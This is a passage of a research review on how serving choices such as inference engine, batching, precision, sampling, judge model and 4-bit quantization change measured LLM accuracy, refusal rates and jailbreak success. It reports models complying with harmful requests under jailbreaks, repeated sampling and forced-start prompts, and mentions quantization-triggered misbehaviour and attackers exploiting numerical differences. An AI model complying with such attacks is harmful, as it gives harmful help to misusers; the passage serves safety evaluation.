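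The effect on scores is much less certain. With the longer limit, Qwen scored 90.2% on FlashAttention and 92.6% on FlashInfer, a difference of six questions. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.03 if six answers went from wrong to right with FlashInfer and none went from right to wrong, but 0.07 if seven went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. Since more than half of the texts changed, there were likely some changes in both directions. Verma tested only one set of questions and draws no conclusion about which kernel is better.

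The shorter limit cut off many answers and lowered the scores to 53.1% and 54.7%, a far larger effect than that of the kernel.

Verma also tested whether the batch changes a model's answer. His results changed when he repeated the test, which shows the risk of relying on small experiments. He first sent one prompt to Qwen3-8B alone and in four different batches. The answer changed from the 58th token on in a batch of eight, but not in batches of 32 or 128. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, gave four different answers, which suggested that such models were twice as sensitive. When he repeated the test five times, Qwen3-8B gave one answer throughout and Qwen3-30B-A3B gave two. Another mixture-of-experts model, gpt-oss-20b, gave between three and four. Rounding might send a token to a different sub-network, but he did not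 record which sub-networks the models used.

### GPU type, GPU count and batch size

Yuan and colleagues ran vLLM in 12 setups, combining two types of GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. They tested two reasoning models and two non-reasoning models under greedy decoding. The table gives standard deviations across the 12 setups in BF16 on two sets of mathematics problems. The figures for length show how much the answer to the same question typically varied.

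| Model | Accuracy, AIME'24 (points) | Accuracy, MATH500 (points) | Length, AIME'24 (tokens) | Length, MATH500 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 9.15 | 1.04 | 9,190 | 2,774 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 4.60 | 1.59 | 9,349 | 4,015 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.71 | 0.83 | 211 | 53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.92 | 0.94 | 119 | 124 |

The paper's abstract describes the largest figure, 9.15 points on AIME'24, as a variation of up to 9% in accuracy. This figure is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst setups was larger. But AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On MATH500 and three sets of programming problems, the standard deviations were between 0.4 and 2.3 points.

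The changes in length are harder to dismiss. The two reasoning models could use up to 32,768 tokens, and their answers to the same AIME problem typically varied in length by more than 9,000 tokens, compared with one or two hundred for the ordinary models. A researcher who reports that a new method shortens a model's reasoning by a few thousand tokens needs to run the model with and without the method on the same setup.

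No single component was clearly responsible. On the L40S, token probabilities were less stable with four GPUs than with two. This was not consistently true on the A100, which was slightly less stable overall. Yuan and colleagues found no clear pattern in accuracy. A changed token often doesn't affect whether the answer is right, so accuracy is a poor way to trace the cause.

Precision made the clearest difference. DeepSeek 7B's answers on MATH500 first diverged after an average of 65 tokens in BF16, 395 in FP16, and about 1,800 in FP32 for the few answers that diverged at all. That share is 2.2% in the paper's main text but 5.8% in an appendix table. In FP32, the standard deviation of accuracy was below 0.8 points for every model and benchmark, and on AIME'24 it was zero.

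This is why the team advises using FP32 for a single greedy run. Their compromise, LayerCast, needs 34% less memory than full FP32. LayerCast would not have corrected Ollama's start token or repetition penalty, because those are not rounding errors.

The team also advises sampling several answers and averaging the scores, which works well against rounding. They tested six setups at temperature 0.7, varying the GPU count and batch size. Across these setups, the standard deviation of DeepSeek 7B's average score on AIME'24 in BF16 was 1.7 points with 16 samples per problem and 0.4 with 64. In FP32 with 64 samples, it was 0.7, no better than in BF16.

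With 30 problems and 64 samples of each, random sampling alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 1.1 points. The standard deviations for all four models were below that, so these results show no remaining effect of GPU count or batch size. When rounding changes a token in a sampled answer, the rest of the text is effectively a new random draw, and averaging over many draws removes most of the difference. Ollama's deficit, however, was as large at temperature 0.7 as under greedy decoding.

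## Experiments on refusals and jailbreaks under different serving setups

Pape and colleagues also measured how the engine affects jailbreaks. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek 7B on JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with the same six programs and twelve seeds as their other tests. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge whether each attack succeeded.

| Program | Llama 3.1 8B, attack success (%) | DeepSeek 7B, attack success (%) | DeepSeek 7B, standard deviation over seeds |
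|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 2.0 | 51.8 | 1.1 |
| transformers | 2.0 | 48.9 | 0.8 |
| llama.cpp | 2.0 | 48.2 | 0.7 |
| LMDeploy | 2.0 | 47.3 | 0.7 |
| SGLang | 2.0 | 47.1 | 1.3 |
| Ollama | 2.0 | 42.9 | 0.3 |

Llama was equally resistant in every setup, but DeepSeek's rate was 8.9 points higher on vLLM than on Ollama. Pape and colleagues conclude that the inference engine is an overlooked security variable.

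Nearly half of the gap comes from Ollama, since the other five engines lie within 4.7 points of each other. Ollama's extra start token and repetition penalty lowered DeepSeek's mathematics scores. These defaults may also explain part of the jailbreak gap, but Pape and colleagues tested removing them only on GSM8K and GPQA. The penalty is the more likely cause, because LMDeploy adds the same start token to DeepSeek's prompts and its rate is close to that of the engines that don't.

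The direction of the gap is also suspicious, because the engine that made DeepSeek worst at mathematics also made it look safest. The judge may have recorded failed attacks because the model's answers were too disrupted to be usable, rather than because the model refused more firmly. Reporting the refusal rate next to the attack success rate would help distinguish lost ability from refusal.

Llama's constant 2% is reassuring but covers few prompts. If the test had 100 prompts and the same two attacks succeeded on every engine, the other 98 never flipped, but the true flip rate on similar prompts could still be as high as about 3%. DeepSeek 7B may also be unusually fragile because it is distilled, meaning its developers trained it on the outputs of a larger model. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) tested over 120 models in *aiXamine* and report a case in which distillation cut a robustness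 score from 56.9 to 2.6 on the same base architecture. Their score measures resistance to misleadingly reworded questions, not to jailbreaks, so it is only indirect evidence about DeepSeek.

### How large a gap chance would produce

The standard deviations in the table are small beside the gap of 8.9 points, but they do not measure how far the scores would move if the benchmark had contained different prompts. The variation between seeds probably comes from the judge, GPT-4o-mini. Scores on SimpleQA, the only other benchmark it graded, also varied between seeds on every engine, while most engines gave exactly the same mathematics score for every seed.

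A rough calculation can estimate that. Pape and colleagues don't state the number of prompts, but JailbreakBench contains 100 harmful requests, and Llama's 2.00% fits two successes in 100. Suppose that any two engines disagree on 20% of prompts, that flips are equally likely in both directions, and that no engine is safer on average. The difference between two engines' scores then has a standard deviation of

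√(0.20 / 100) = 0.045, or 4.5 points

If both engines contribute equally and independently to that difference, each score has a standard deviation of 4.5 / √2, or 3.2 points. The highest and lowest of six independent normal values are 2.53 standard deviations apart on average, so the expected spread is about 8 points. A spread of 8.9 points or more would occur by chance about 35% of the time.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed churn, which Pape and colleagues don't report for this test. With a churn of 10%, the expected spread falls to 5.7 points, and a spread of 8.9 would occur only slightly more than 5% of the time. DeepSeek's final answers on GSM8K differed between Ollama and transformers on 27% of questions, so a churn of 20% is plausible for that pair. But GSM8K answers are numbers, which can change in more ways than a yes-or-no label, and the five programs other than Ollama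 agree with each other somewhat more closely than a churn of 20% would suggest.

On these prompts, DeepSeek probably does give harmful help more often with vLLM than with Ollama, and it would do so again if retested, so the gap need not be a measurement error. It is unclear whether the same would hold for other harmful prompts.

Labels for individual prompts would help show whether the 8.9-point gap between vLLM and Ollama is more than chance. The gap is about nine prompts. If nine attacks succeeded on vLLM but failed on Ollama, and none did the reverse, McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.004. If 14 changed in that direction and five in the other, it gives 0.06. Even the smaller value overstates the evidence, because vLLM and Ollama are the most extreme of 15 possible pairs. Pape and colleagues recommend publishing results for each prompt.

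More prompts would also help. With 1,000 prompts and the same 20% churn, the spread expected from chance drops to 2.5 points, so a gap of 8.9 points would be clear evidence of a real difference. Finding out whether the defaults caused the gap would require rerunning the test on Ollama with the start token removed and the penalty off. A rise to about 48% would point to the defaults.

### Refusals when only the batch changes

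Kadadekar kept the inference engine fixed and varied the batch. The paper combines four studies of small models, all with greedy decoding. The models took three kinds of safety test (harmful requests, jailbreak-style prompts and BBQ's questions about social bias) and, as a control, answered questions about general knowledge, science and truthfulness. If batching changes the safety and control answers equally often, the instability isn't specific to safety.

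The initial study used three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and batches of up to 32 requests. Safety labels flipped in 0.51% of cases and capability labels in 0.14%. The hand review mentioned earlier kept only 17 of 63 flagged cases, which lowers the safety rate to about 0.16%, almost the same as the capability rate. Scoring errors may therefore have created most of the original difference, which had looked like a specific weakness in refusals.

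Kadadekar then extended the test to 15 models and 127,224 scored answers. Safety labels now flipped 0.94 times as often as capability labels. Flip rates varied much more between models, from 0% to 2.39%. The type of alignment training did not predict which models were fragile, although 15 models are too few to rule out a connection. The share of answers whose text changed predicted fragility much better, with a correlation of 0.91. Some of that correlation is inevitable, because a label can't flip unless the text changes, but testers can still use the measure as an easy way to find models that need a closer look.

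In the 15-model study, 159 answers flipped from compliance to refusal and 81 flipped the other way, so batching made these models slightly more cautious overall. The same prompt could count once for each batch size, so the evidence is weaker than 240 independent flips would be. The study labeled answers by matching simple text patterns, so many of these flips may just be reworded refusals.

In another study, Kadadekar kept the batch size at eight and varied the other requests in the batch. This matters on a public server, where strangers' requests share a batch. Kadadekar found no overall effect, but this rules out only a large one, because the study could not detect shifts smaller than 4.7 points, nearly 30 times the corrected flip rate of 0.16%. Kadadekar could also confirm that the requests had run together in only 22.1% of cases.

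Only 31 answers flipped, but 28 of them became unsafe, which would be almost impossible by chance if the flips were independent. They come from three conditions, however, and the published percentages fit 8 of 9, 9 of 10 and 11 of 12 flips being towards unsafe answers, so the same unstable prompts may have flipped in all three. In that case the evidence amounts to about ten prompts, and nine out of ten has a p-value of 0.02. The paper also describes this study's scoring inconsistently, as pattern matching in one place and as done by a small language model in another. The 15-model study leaned the other way, so the direction probably depends on the models and prompts, rather than batching generally making models less safe.

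In the last study, Kadadekar tested the cause by rerunning 55 cases that had flipped in the initial study, using vLLM on an H100. With the standard kernels, 22 labels flipped. With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, no labels or text changed. Only the kernels differed between the two runs, so this is strong evidence that rounding caused the 22 flips. The 22 in 55 rate does not estimate how often refusals flip, because every case had flipped before. Kadadekar reports no hand review of the 22, so some may again be refusals in different words.

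The other 33 cases did not flip again even with standard kernels. A case that flips on one machine may be stable on another, so a tester can't reuse one list of fragile prompts on every stack.

Kadadekar recommends testing refusals at the batch setting and on the kernels that the real service uses, but advises against treating batching as a leading safety risk. The evidence supports this for models of this size, but doesn't extend to large models spread over many GPUs or to reasoning models.

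### When a stable rate is not enough

If a change of serving setup turns about as many refusals into harmful answers as the reverse, the rate of harmful answers stays close to the one measured in the safety test. That rate is then a good guide to the total harm from ordinary misuse, however many individual answers changed. It is a worse guide when a few harmful answers could do most of the damage.

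The earlier example of 400 harmful prompts shows one reason. Engine A complied with 80 of them and engine B with 88, but at least one engine complied with 104. Someone who can try both gets help with 26% of the prompts, although neither engine complies with more than 22%. On a busy server, a person doesn't need a second engine, because sending the same request at another time puts it in a different batch.

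Flips also can't cancel out if a model refused every prompt in its safety test, because any flip in deployment is then towards harm. Suppose 0.08% of harmful prompts flip, half of Kadadekar's corrected rate. A test with 100 prompts has about an 8% chance of including at least one of them, and a tester would need about 3,700 prompts for a 95% chance. A service that received a million harmful requests would answer about 800. Most of these would probably be borderline requests, since rounding can reverse only near ties, but not necessarily all.

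Kadadekar similarly defends studying such low rates. In this view, refusal tests should check whether the serving setup changes a model's responses to prompts it should always decline, because a small average change can hide this. Security studies cited by Pape and colleagues show that attackers can also deliberately exploit numerical differences between platforms.

### Seeds and temperature

Ordinary sampling changes refusals far more often than batching did in Kadadekar's tests. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each prompt ran at four temperatures, with five seeds per temperature, giving 70,080 answers in total. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which at least one of the five seeds got a different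 label.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

Over all 20 runs of each prompt, between 18% and 28% of prompts changed label at least once, depending on the model.

These percentages compare all five seeds, whereas churn compares only two runs. If one seed differs from the other four, 4 of the 10 possible pairs of runs disagree, and if the seeds split three to two, 6 of the 10 do. Churn is therefore roughly half of each percentage, or about 6% to 12% at temperature 1.

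A churn of that size has little effect on the overall rate. With 876 prompts and a churn of 10%, the difference in rate between two runs has a standard deviation of only 1.1 points. Sampling causes more flips than most changes to the stack, but a tester can average them out by taking more samples.

The labels that changed at temperature 0 are harder to explain, because greedy decoding doesn't use the seed. Larsen ran vLLM with its default kernels and batches of 32, so rounding is an obvious possible cause. Comparing the texts supports this, since Llama wrote the same answer for all five seeds on 73.4% of prompts and Qwen2.5 on only 17.6%.

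The judge, Claude, also caused some of the flips. Among prompts with five identical answers, it still gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 prompts for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen2.5. Larsen concludes that at least 9 of Qwen2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 came from the judge. The true number could be much higher. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 prompts, it would have caused about 51 flips by itself, more than half of the 81. For Llama, the same reasoning gives one or two flips out of about 45, so most of Llama's flips seem to come from inference.

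Part of the judge's inconsistency arose because Larsen set no temperature for Claude, so it ran at the default of 1.0.

Larsen's figures at temperature 0 are still much higher than Kadadekar's, but the experiments differ in several ways that would produce such a gap. Larsen labelled responses as refusal, partial help or compliance, so a change from refusal to partial help counts as a flip. The average share of unstable prompts over all 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial help as compliance, and to 11.4% when Larsen counted it as refusal. Larsen's prompts also include 112 requests for copyrighted text. Of these, 89% were highly unstable (fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed), while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were. Much of the instability is therefore about quoting songs or books, where the models seem to have no settled policy, rather than helping someone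 hurt people.

The same caution applies to Larsen's estimate of how easily someone could get a harmful answer by asking repeatedly. Models complied at least once on 454 combinations of prompt and model, about 13% of the total, and the median number of attempts needed for these was two. That median means models complied with the typical prompt in this group about half the time, whereas Larsen presents the result as a weakness even in prompts that models usually refuse. Prompts that rarely get harmful answers are mostly missing from the group, because a model that complies in 1% of samples has an 82% chance of not complying in any of 20 runs.

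In later work, *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) models attack success as a function of the temperature, the number of altered versions of a prompt, and the number of answers sampled for each version. An attack success rate reported without these three values is incomplete, and readers also need to know which inference engine produced it.

### Changing the judge

Changing the judge can move a safety score more than any change of engine or batch described so far, even though the model's answers stay the same. Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5. The two judges disagreed on 10.9% of about 35,000 answers. Llama 3.1 70B labeled 87.0% of the answers as refusals and Claude labeled 80.4%, a difference of 6.6 points. Unlike the flips from sampling, these disagreements mostly go one way because Claude was stricter about what counts as a refusal,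 so adding more answers would not average them out.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges on 596 answers that people had already labelled. Precision is the share of a judge's flagged answers that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags. Together with the number of harmful answers, they determine the attack success rate that each judge would report.

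| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The HarmBench classifier is trained specifically to recognise harmful answers. The other three are small general-purpose models following a short instruction. Gao did not tune that instruction, so its wording may explain part of their poor recall, and stronger models would probably do better. Even so, a paper could report the same set of answers as 3% or 53% harmful, depending on which model judged them.

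The judge's own stack also matters. Gao ran the HarmBench classifier in 4-bit form, and its labels matched the original's on 98.7% of the answers. The remaining 1.3% is small in most contexts, but it is about eight times Kadadekar's corrected flip rate.

GPT-4o-mini, which judged the JailbreakBench answers, was one of three judges that *ATTCK-R* (2026) compared with human labels on 300 conversations. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 66%, while the open model gpt-oss-20b scored 86%. The instructions and conversations differed from those in the engine comparison, so this result is only a reason to check the judge.

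Judge errors don't necessarily invalidate a comparison between two engines. If a share π of the answers is harmful, and a judge flags a share r of the harmful answers and a share f of the harmless ones, the measured rate is

r × π + f × (1 − π)

When r and f are the same for both engines, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (r − f), so the judge's errors can shrink a difference but not create one. For the HarmBench classifier in Gao's test, r − f is about 0.81, so a true gap of 8.9 points would be measured as 7.2. For Qwen2.5-7B, r − f is about 0.17, and the same gap would be measured as 1.5 points.

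If a judge's errors depend on the engine, it can create a gap in measured harmfulness even when the model's answers are equally harmful on both engines. Suppose half of a model's answers are harmful on both vLLM and Ollama, but Ollama's repetition penalty makes the wording so odd that the judge detects only 75% of the harmful answers, compared with 90% on vLLM. Ignoring false alarms, the measured rates would be 37.5% on Ollama and 45% on vLLM. That 7.5-point gap is nearly as large as the one Pape and colleagues found.

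Judges make different errors on different kinds of text. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of answers to plain harmful requests for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B. The test set contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, so guessing would have scored 50%.

These accuracies are much lower than in Gao's test, mainly because the answers were harder to judge. People labelled 6,642 answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge recognises. The near-chance results therefore apply to disputed answers, not to a whole benchmark. They are still relevant to comparisons of engines, since the labels of disputed answers are the most likely to change.

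Schwinn and colleagues also show how repeated attempts can inflate a score. Some attacks generate thousands of answers and count as successful if the judge flags any of them. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, an attack that produces 100 harmless answers has a 63% chance of being recorded as a success. The recommendation to take many samples per prompt is sound for measuring a rate, but following it can inflate the score when a single flagged answer counts as a success.

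Changing the judge can even reverse which of two models looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak that, according to a rule-based judge, succeeded on 24% of prompts with Claude Haiku and 40% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT judged the attack, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Other evidence is more favourable to judges. Deniz and colleagues scored their whole set of tests with each of two general-purpose judges and report almost perfect agreement on the combined scores in each area. This suggests that competent judges agree well enough to rank models on broad averages, although two judges can share the same mistakes. Averaging over many tests can also hide disagreements about single answers, which matter in an engine comparison on 100 prompts where nine labels make up the whole effect.

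## Quantized copies compared with random changes of the same size

People who run a language model on a phone or laptop usually run a quantized copy, in which each 16-bit weight has been rounded to about 4 bits so that the model takes up about a quarter of the space. This copy may refuse different requests from the original that the developer tested. Rounding changes some individual refusals, as almost any change to the inference stack does, but researchers disagree about whether it also changes the overall refusal rate.

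### Rounding weights to 4 bits

Four bits can represent only 16 values, so quantization software groups the weights into small blocks, often of 32 or 64, and gives each block its own scale s. In one simple scheme, the software divides each weight w by s and stores the nearest whole number q from −8 to 7. When the model runs, the engine uses s × q in place of w. If s is 0.1, a weight of 0.234 is stored as 2 and the engine uses 0.2, an error of −0.034.

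*Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) treats rounding errors as spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2, where s is the step size. Over the same range, 4-bit rounding has 15 steps and 8-bit rounding has 255, so 8-bit errors are about 17 times smaller. Storing the scales takes extra space. A block of 64 4-bit weights with a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset needs 4 + 32/64 = 4.5 bits per weight.

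Most 4-bit copies are labeled GGUF, AWQ or GPTQ. GGUF is the file format that llama.cpp and Ollama use, and it allows many rounding schemes. One popular scheme is Q4_K_M. The "4" is the nominal number of bits, "K" refers to a newer family of schemes that groups 256 weights and stores several scales for each group, and "M" is the medium-sized variant. AWQ and GPTQ are methods that use sample text, called calibration data, to choose the rounded values.

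In *AWQ* (2023), Lin, Tang and colleagues found that about 1% of the weights matter far more than the rest, because they multiply the largest inputs. AWQ multiplies these weights by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor. In the example above, doubling 0.234 gives 0.468, which rounds to 0.5, and halving that gives 0.25. The error is now +0.016, which is smaller and has the opposite sign. In *GPTQ* (2022), Frantar, Ashkboos and Hoefler introduced a method that estimates how errors in different weights combine and adjusts other weights to compensate. Two 4-bit copies of a model that are the same size can therefore contain quite different errors.

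Quantization falls between a change of stack and a change of model. In practice it resembles switching to another engine, because nobody retrains the model, the copy keeps its name, and the usual purpose is to save memory. But the file contains different weights, and the errors in them are large and remain whichever engine runs the file. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, measured a typical error of about 9% of a weight matrix's overall size, whereas rounding a number to BF16 changes it by at most 0.4%. An attacker can even build a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once quantized.

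### An audit of 51 model and format pairs

People who check a quantized copy usually look at the quality of its text first. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether good text is a sign that the copy still refuses the requests that the original refused. The audit covers 51 combinations of model and format (45 quantized copies and six reference copies), drawn from six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

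The main quality measure, BERTScore, compares the meaning of an answer with that of a reference text. Kadadekar called a copy a "hidden danger" if its quality fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. Nine copies met this definition, and a tenth missed it only because its quality fell by slightly more than 2 points. The table shows all ten, with changes in points.

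| Model | Format | BERTScore | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |
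| Mistral 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | −2.1 | −11.4 |

The table includes seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies and three of the 34 GGUF copies. Those three GGUF copies are all below 4 bits. Even the smallest loss, 11.4 points, is unlikely to be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with 220 prompts per copy, so that loss is a net change of 25 prompts. If 20% of the labels had flipped at random, the net change would have a standard deviation of 6.6 prompts.

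The labels are less certain. Kadadekar used gemma3:12b, a Google model, as the main judge and had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 answers. The two agreed on 89.9% of them, and the second judge's labels left all ten copies in the same category. But no person checked the answers, and the size of the effect depends on the labelling method. The largest falls in the table are 62 points for AWQ and 68 for GPTQ, while the largest changes by the judge's labels are 57 and 51. For one Mistral copy, the refusal rates from simple phrase matching and from the judge differed by 65 points.

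Kadadekar also ran each format in different software, with the GGUF copies in Ollama, the AWQ copies in AutoAWQ and the GPTQ copies in AutoGPTQ. The number of copies in each group suggests that the references were GGUF files too. If so, every AWQ and GPTQ result combines the effect of rounding with the effect of changing software. Ollama's hidden defaults have distorted other comparisons, and rounding alone seems unlikely to raise BERTScore by 8 points, as happened with Llama 3.2 1B. The losses may well be real for those copies in that software, but they don't measure the effect of 4-bit rounding by itself. Running the unquantized models in the same software as the AWQ copies would separate the effect of rounding from that of the software.

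At least for models of up to 7 billion parameters, the audit does support its main conclusion that a model needs a refusal test even if it writes good text.

### Paired tests with an 8-bit control

Kaya's study is smaller but isolates the effect of rounding better. It covers Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. For the main comparisons, Kaya ran each original model and its quantized copies in the same software on one Apple computer, with greedy decoding. Kaya also regenerated 100 answers from each of two models with unchanged weights, and every answer came out identical, so there was no noise between runs.

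Kaya also pre-registered the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data for them, which makes it harder to pick a favourable comparison afterwards. However, the plan was in a private repository and grew in stages over five days.

In the free-start test, the model received one of 400 jailbreak prompts and generated its answer from the first word. In the forced-start test, the software supplied the opening words of a compliant answer to one of 562 harmful requests, and Kaya measured how often the model continued with harmful content. The forced-start test measures how firmly a model refuses once its answer has begun to comply. It is not meant as a realistic attack, since someone who has the weights can remove the safety training directly.

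The 8-bit copies served as a control because they predict ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals, but only 7% to 35% of their forced-start answers matched the original's word for word. The label from the judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, changed on 9.6% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B, 10.1% for Llama and 3.0% for Qwen3-4B. The overall rates of harmful answers changed by +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, none of them significant.

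A tester who only counted changed labels would therefore have found apparent damage even though the overall rate had hardly moved. The 4-bit copies had about twice as much churn, between 8% and 18.5%. But Kaya also tested two of the models with sampling, and two runs of the original disagreed on 15% of prompts for one model and 19% for the other.

Two of the 4-bit copies did shift, in opposite directions. In the free start, the original Llama complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts and its 4-bit copy with 34.8%, a drop of 10.3 points when calculated before rounding. The label changed on 67 prompts, 54 from compliance to non-compliance and 13 the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a million times.

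Kaya had first noticed the effect on 200 other prompts, where the drop was 14.5 points, and then tested it on new ones. On the first set, Qwen3-4B had complied 10 points more often at 4 bits. On the new prompts, the increase was 3.8 points and no longer significant after correction for multiple tests, which shows that the most striking early results can be misleading.

The 4-bit copy of Llama also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, 15.2% compared with 9.5%, but its refusal rate on plainly worded harmless requests barely changed. Llama's lower rate therefore did not come from better judgement about harm. The comparison on jailbreak-style requests was not pre-registered.

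Qwen2.5-3B changed in the forced start, continuing with harmful content on 18.0% of requests originally and 24.2% at 4 bits. Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of answers by hand, without knowing which copy wrote which answer, and estimated a much larger increase of 19.4 points, with a confidence interval from 6 to 33. Most of the gap probably comes from answers that reached the 128-token limit. The judge tended to count harm only if it was already in the text, while Kaya also counted answers that had clearly begun to provide it. Both estimates show an increase, but Kaya was the only human labeller.

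Neither shift appeared in the other test. Llama didn't change in the forced start, and Qwen2.5-3B didn't change significantly in the free start. The three models together showed no significant shift in the forced start.

### Reversing, shuffling and scaling the error

The direction of these shifts might be the same for any change to a given model's weights as large as 4-bit rounding, or it might depend on the particular errors that rounding produced. To find out, Kaya built copies with other errors of the same size. Randomising a program's memory layout is the same kind of control.

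The 4-bit copy is W + E, where W is the original weights and E is the rounding errors. One control reversed the sign of every error, giving W − E. Three controls shuffled the errors within each block, and three replaced them with random numbers from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Two more copies used half and double the real errors, respectively. For each model, the table shows the change in harmful or compliant answers, in points, on the test where that model had shifted. It also includes copies made with other quantization methods.

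| Copy | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit control | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Error reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Errors shuffled, average of three | +0.6 | −4.8 |
| Gaussian errors, average of three | +0.2 | +2.5 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | failed | −5.2 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

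A simple approximation accounts for most of this. If R is the rate of harmful answers and the errors are small enough, then

R(W + aE) ≈ R(W) + a × k

where a is the amount by which Kaya scaled the error and k is the effect of that particular pattern of errors. Reversing the error means a = −1, so the shift should change sign, and doubling the error should roughly double the shift. The estimates follow this pattern, with k about +4.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −7.2 for Llama. The reversed copies' own shifts are not quite significant, but both differ clearly from those of the real 4-bit copies.

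If any disturbance of that size pushed the model in the same direction, the real and reversed errors would have had similar effects. Llama may show a little of this, since its shifts under the real and reversed errors average −3.3 points. Up to a third of its drop may therefore not depend on the sign of the error.

Refusals changed by an average of +0.4 points across the six random copies for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama, both compatible with zero. Individual copies varied more, with Llama's ranging from −7.3 to +6.5 points. Random changes of this size therefore don't consistently raise or lower refusals, but a single one can still shift them by several points.

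It is less clear that real rounding errors are worse than random ones. The six random shifts for Llama have a standard deviation of 5.0 points, and the shift for the real 4-bit copy is only about 1.8 standard deviations from their average. For Qwen2.5-3B the distance is about 2.8. Kaya's confidence intervals for the difference between real and random errors comfortably exclude zero, but they account only for the choice of prompts, not for having just six random copies. Treating 512 runs of 16 binaries as 512 layouts is a similar mistake. Kaya acknowledges that six draws give only a rough idea of the range. The experiment shows that the direction of the shift depends on the particular errors, but the 4-bit copy of Llama could be an unlucky draw.

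In the earlier model y = μ + b + e, the shift is part of the setup bias b, because the errors in each 4-bit file are fixed. The shift would vary from file to file, like the effect of link order, so testing a single file can't show the average effect of 4-bit quantization.

No test simpler than a refusal test predicted which copies would shift. Llama with half the error predicted ordinary text almost as well as the original, but its compliance rate on jailbreak prompts was 5.8 points lower. MXFP4, another 4-bit format, made Qwen2.5-3B worse at predicting text than its default 4-bit format did, but barely changed its forced-start rate.

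Measurements inside the models did no better. Researchers can identify a direction in a model's internal state associated with refusing. In Kaya's tests, the real rounding error moved both models along this direction as expected, but one of the Gaussian copies of Qwen2.5-3B moved nearly as far without becoming more compliant. Kadadekar found that the direction was nearly the same in every AWQ and GPTQ copy, including those that had lost most of their refusals.

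### Why the audits disagree

The two studies conflict most directly on Llama 3.2 3B. In Kadadekar's audit, AWQ and GPTQ each cut the model's refusal rate by more than 20 points. In Kaya's free-start test, AWQ had no significant effect and GPTQ made the model comply less often. The studies used different prompts. They also used different AWQ and GPTQ software, so their two AWQ files contain different quantization errors.

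The studies agree much more closely on Q4_K_M. By the judge's labels, it never changed refusals by more than 3 points in the audit, and Kaya found no significant shift in either model. In both studies, the quantized file probably ran in the same software as its reference. This is further reason to suspect that part of the audit's AWQ and GPTQ losses came from the switch of software, although Q4_K_M may also change model behavior less than those formats do.

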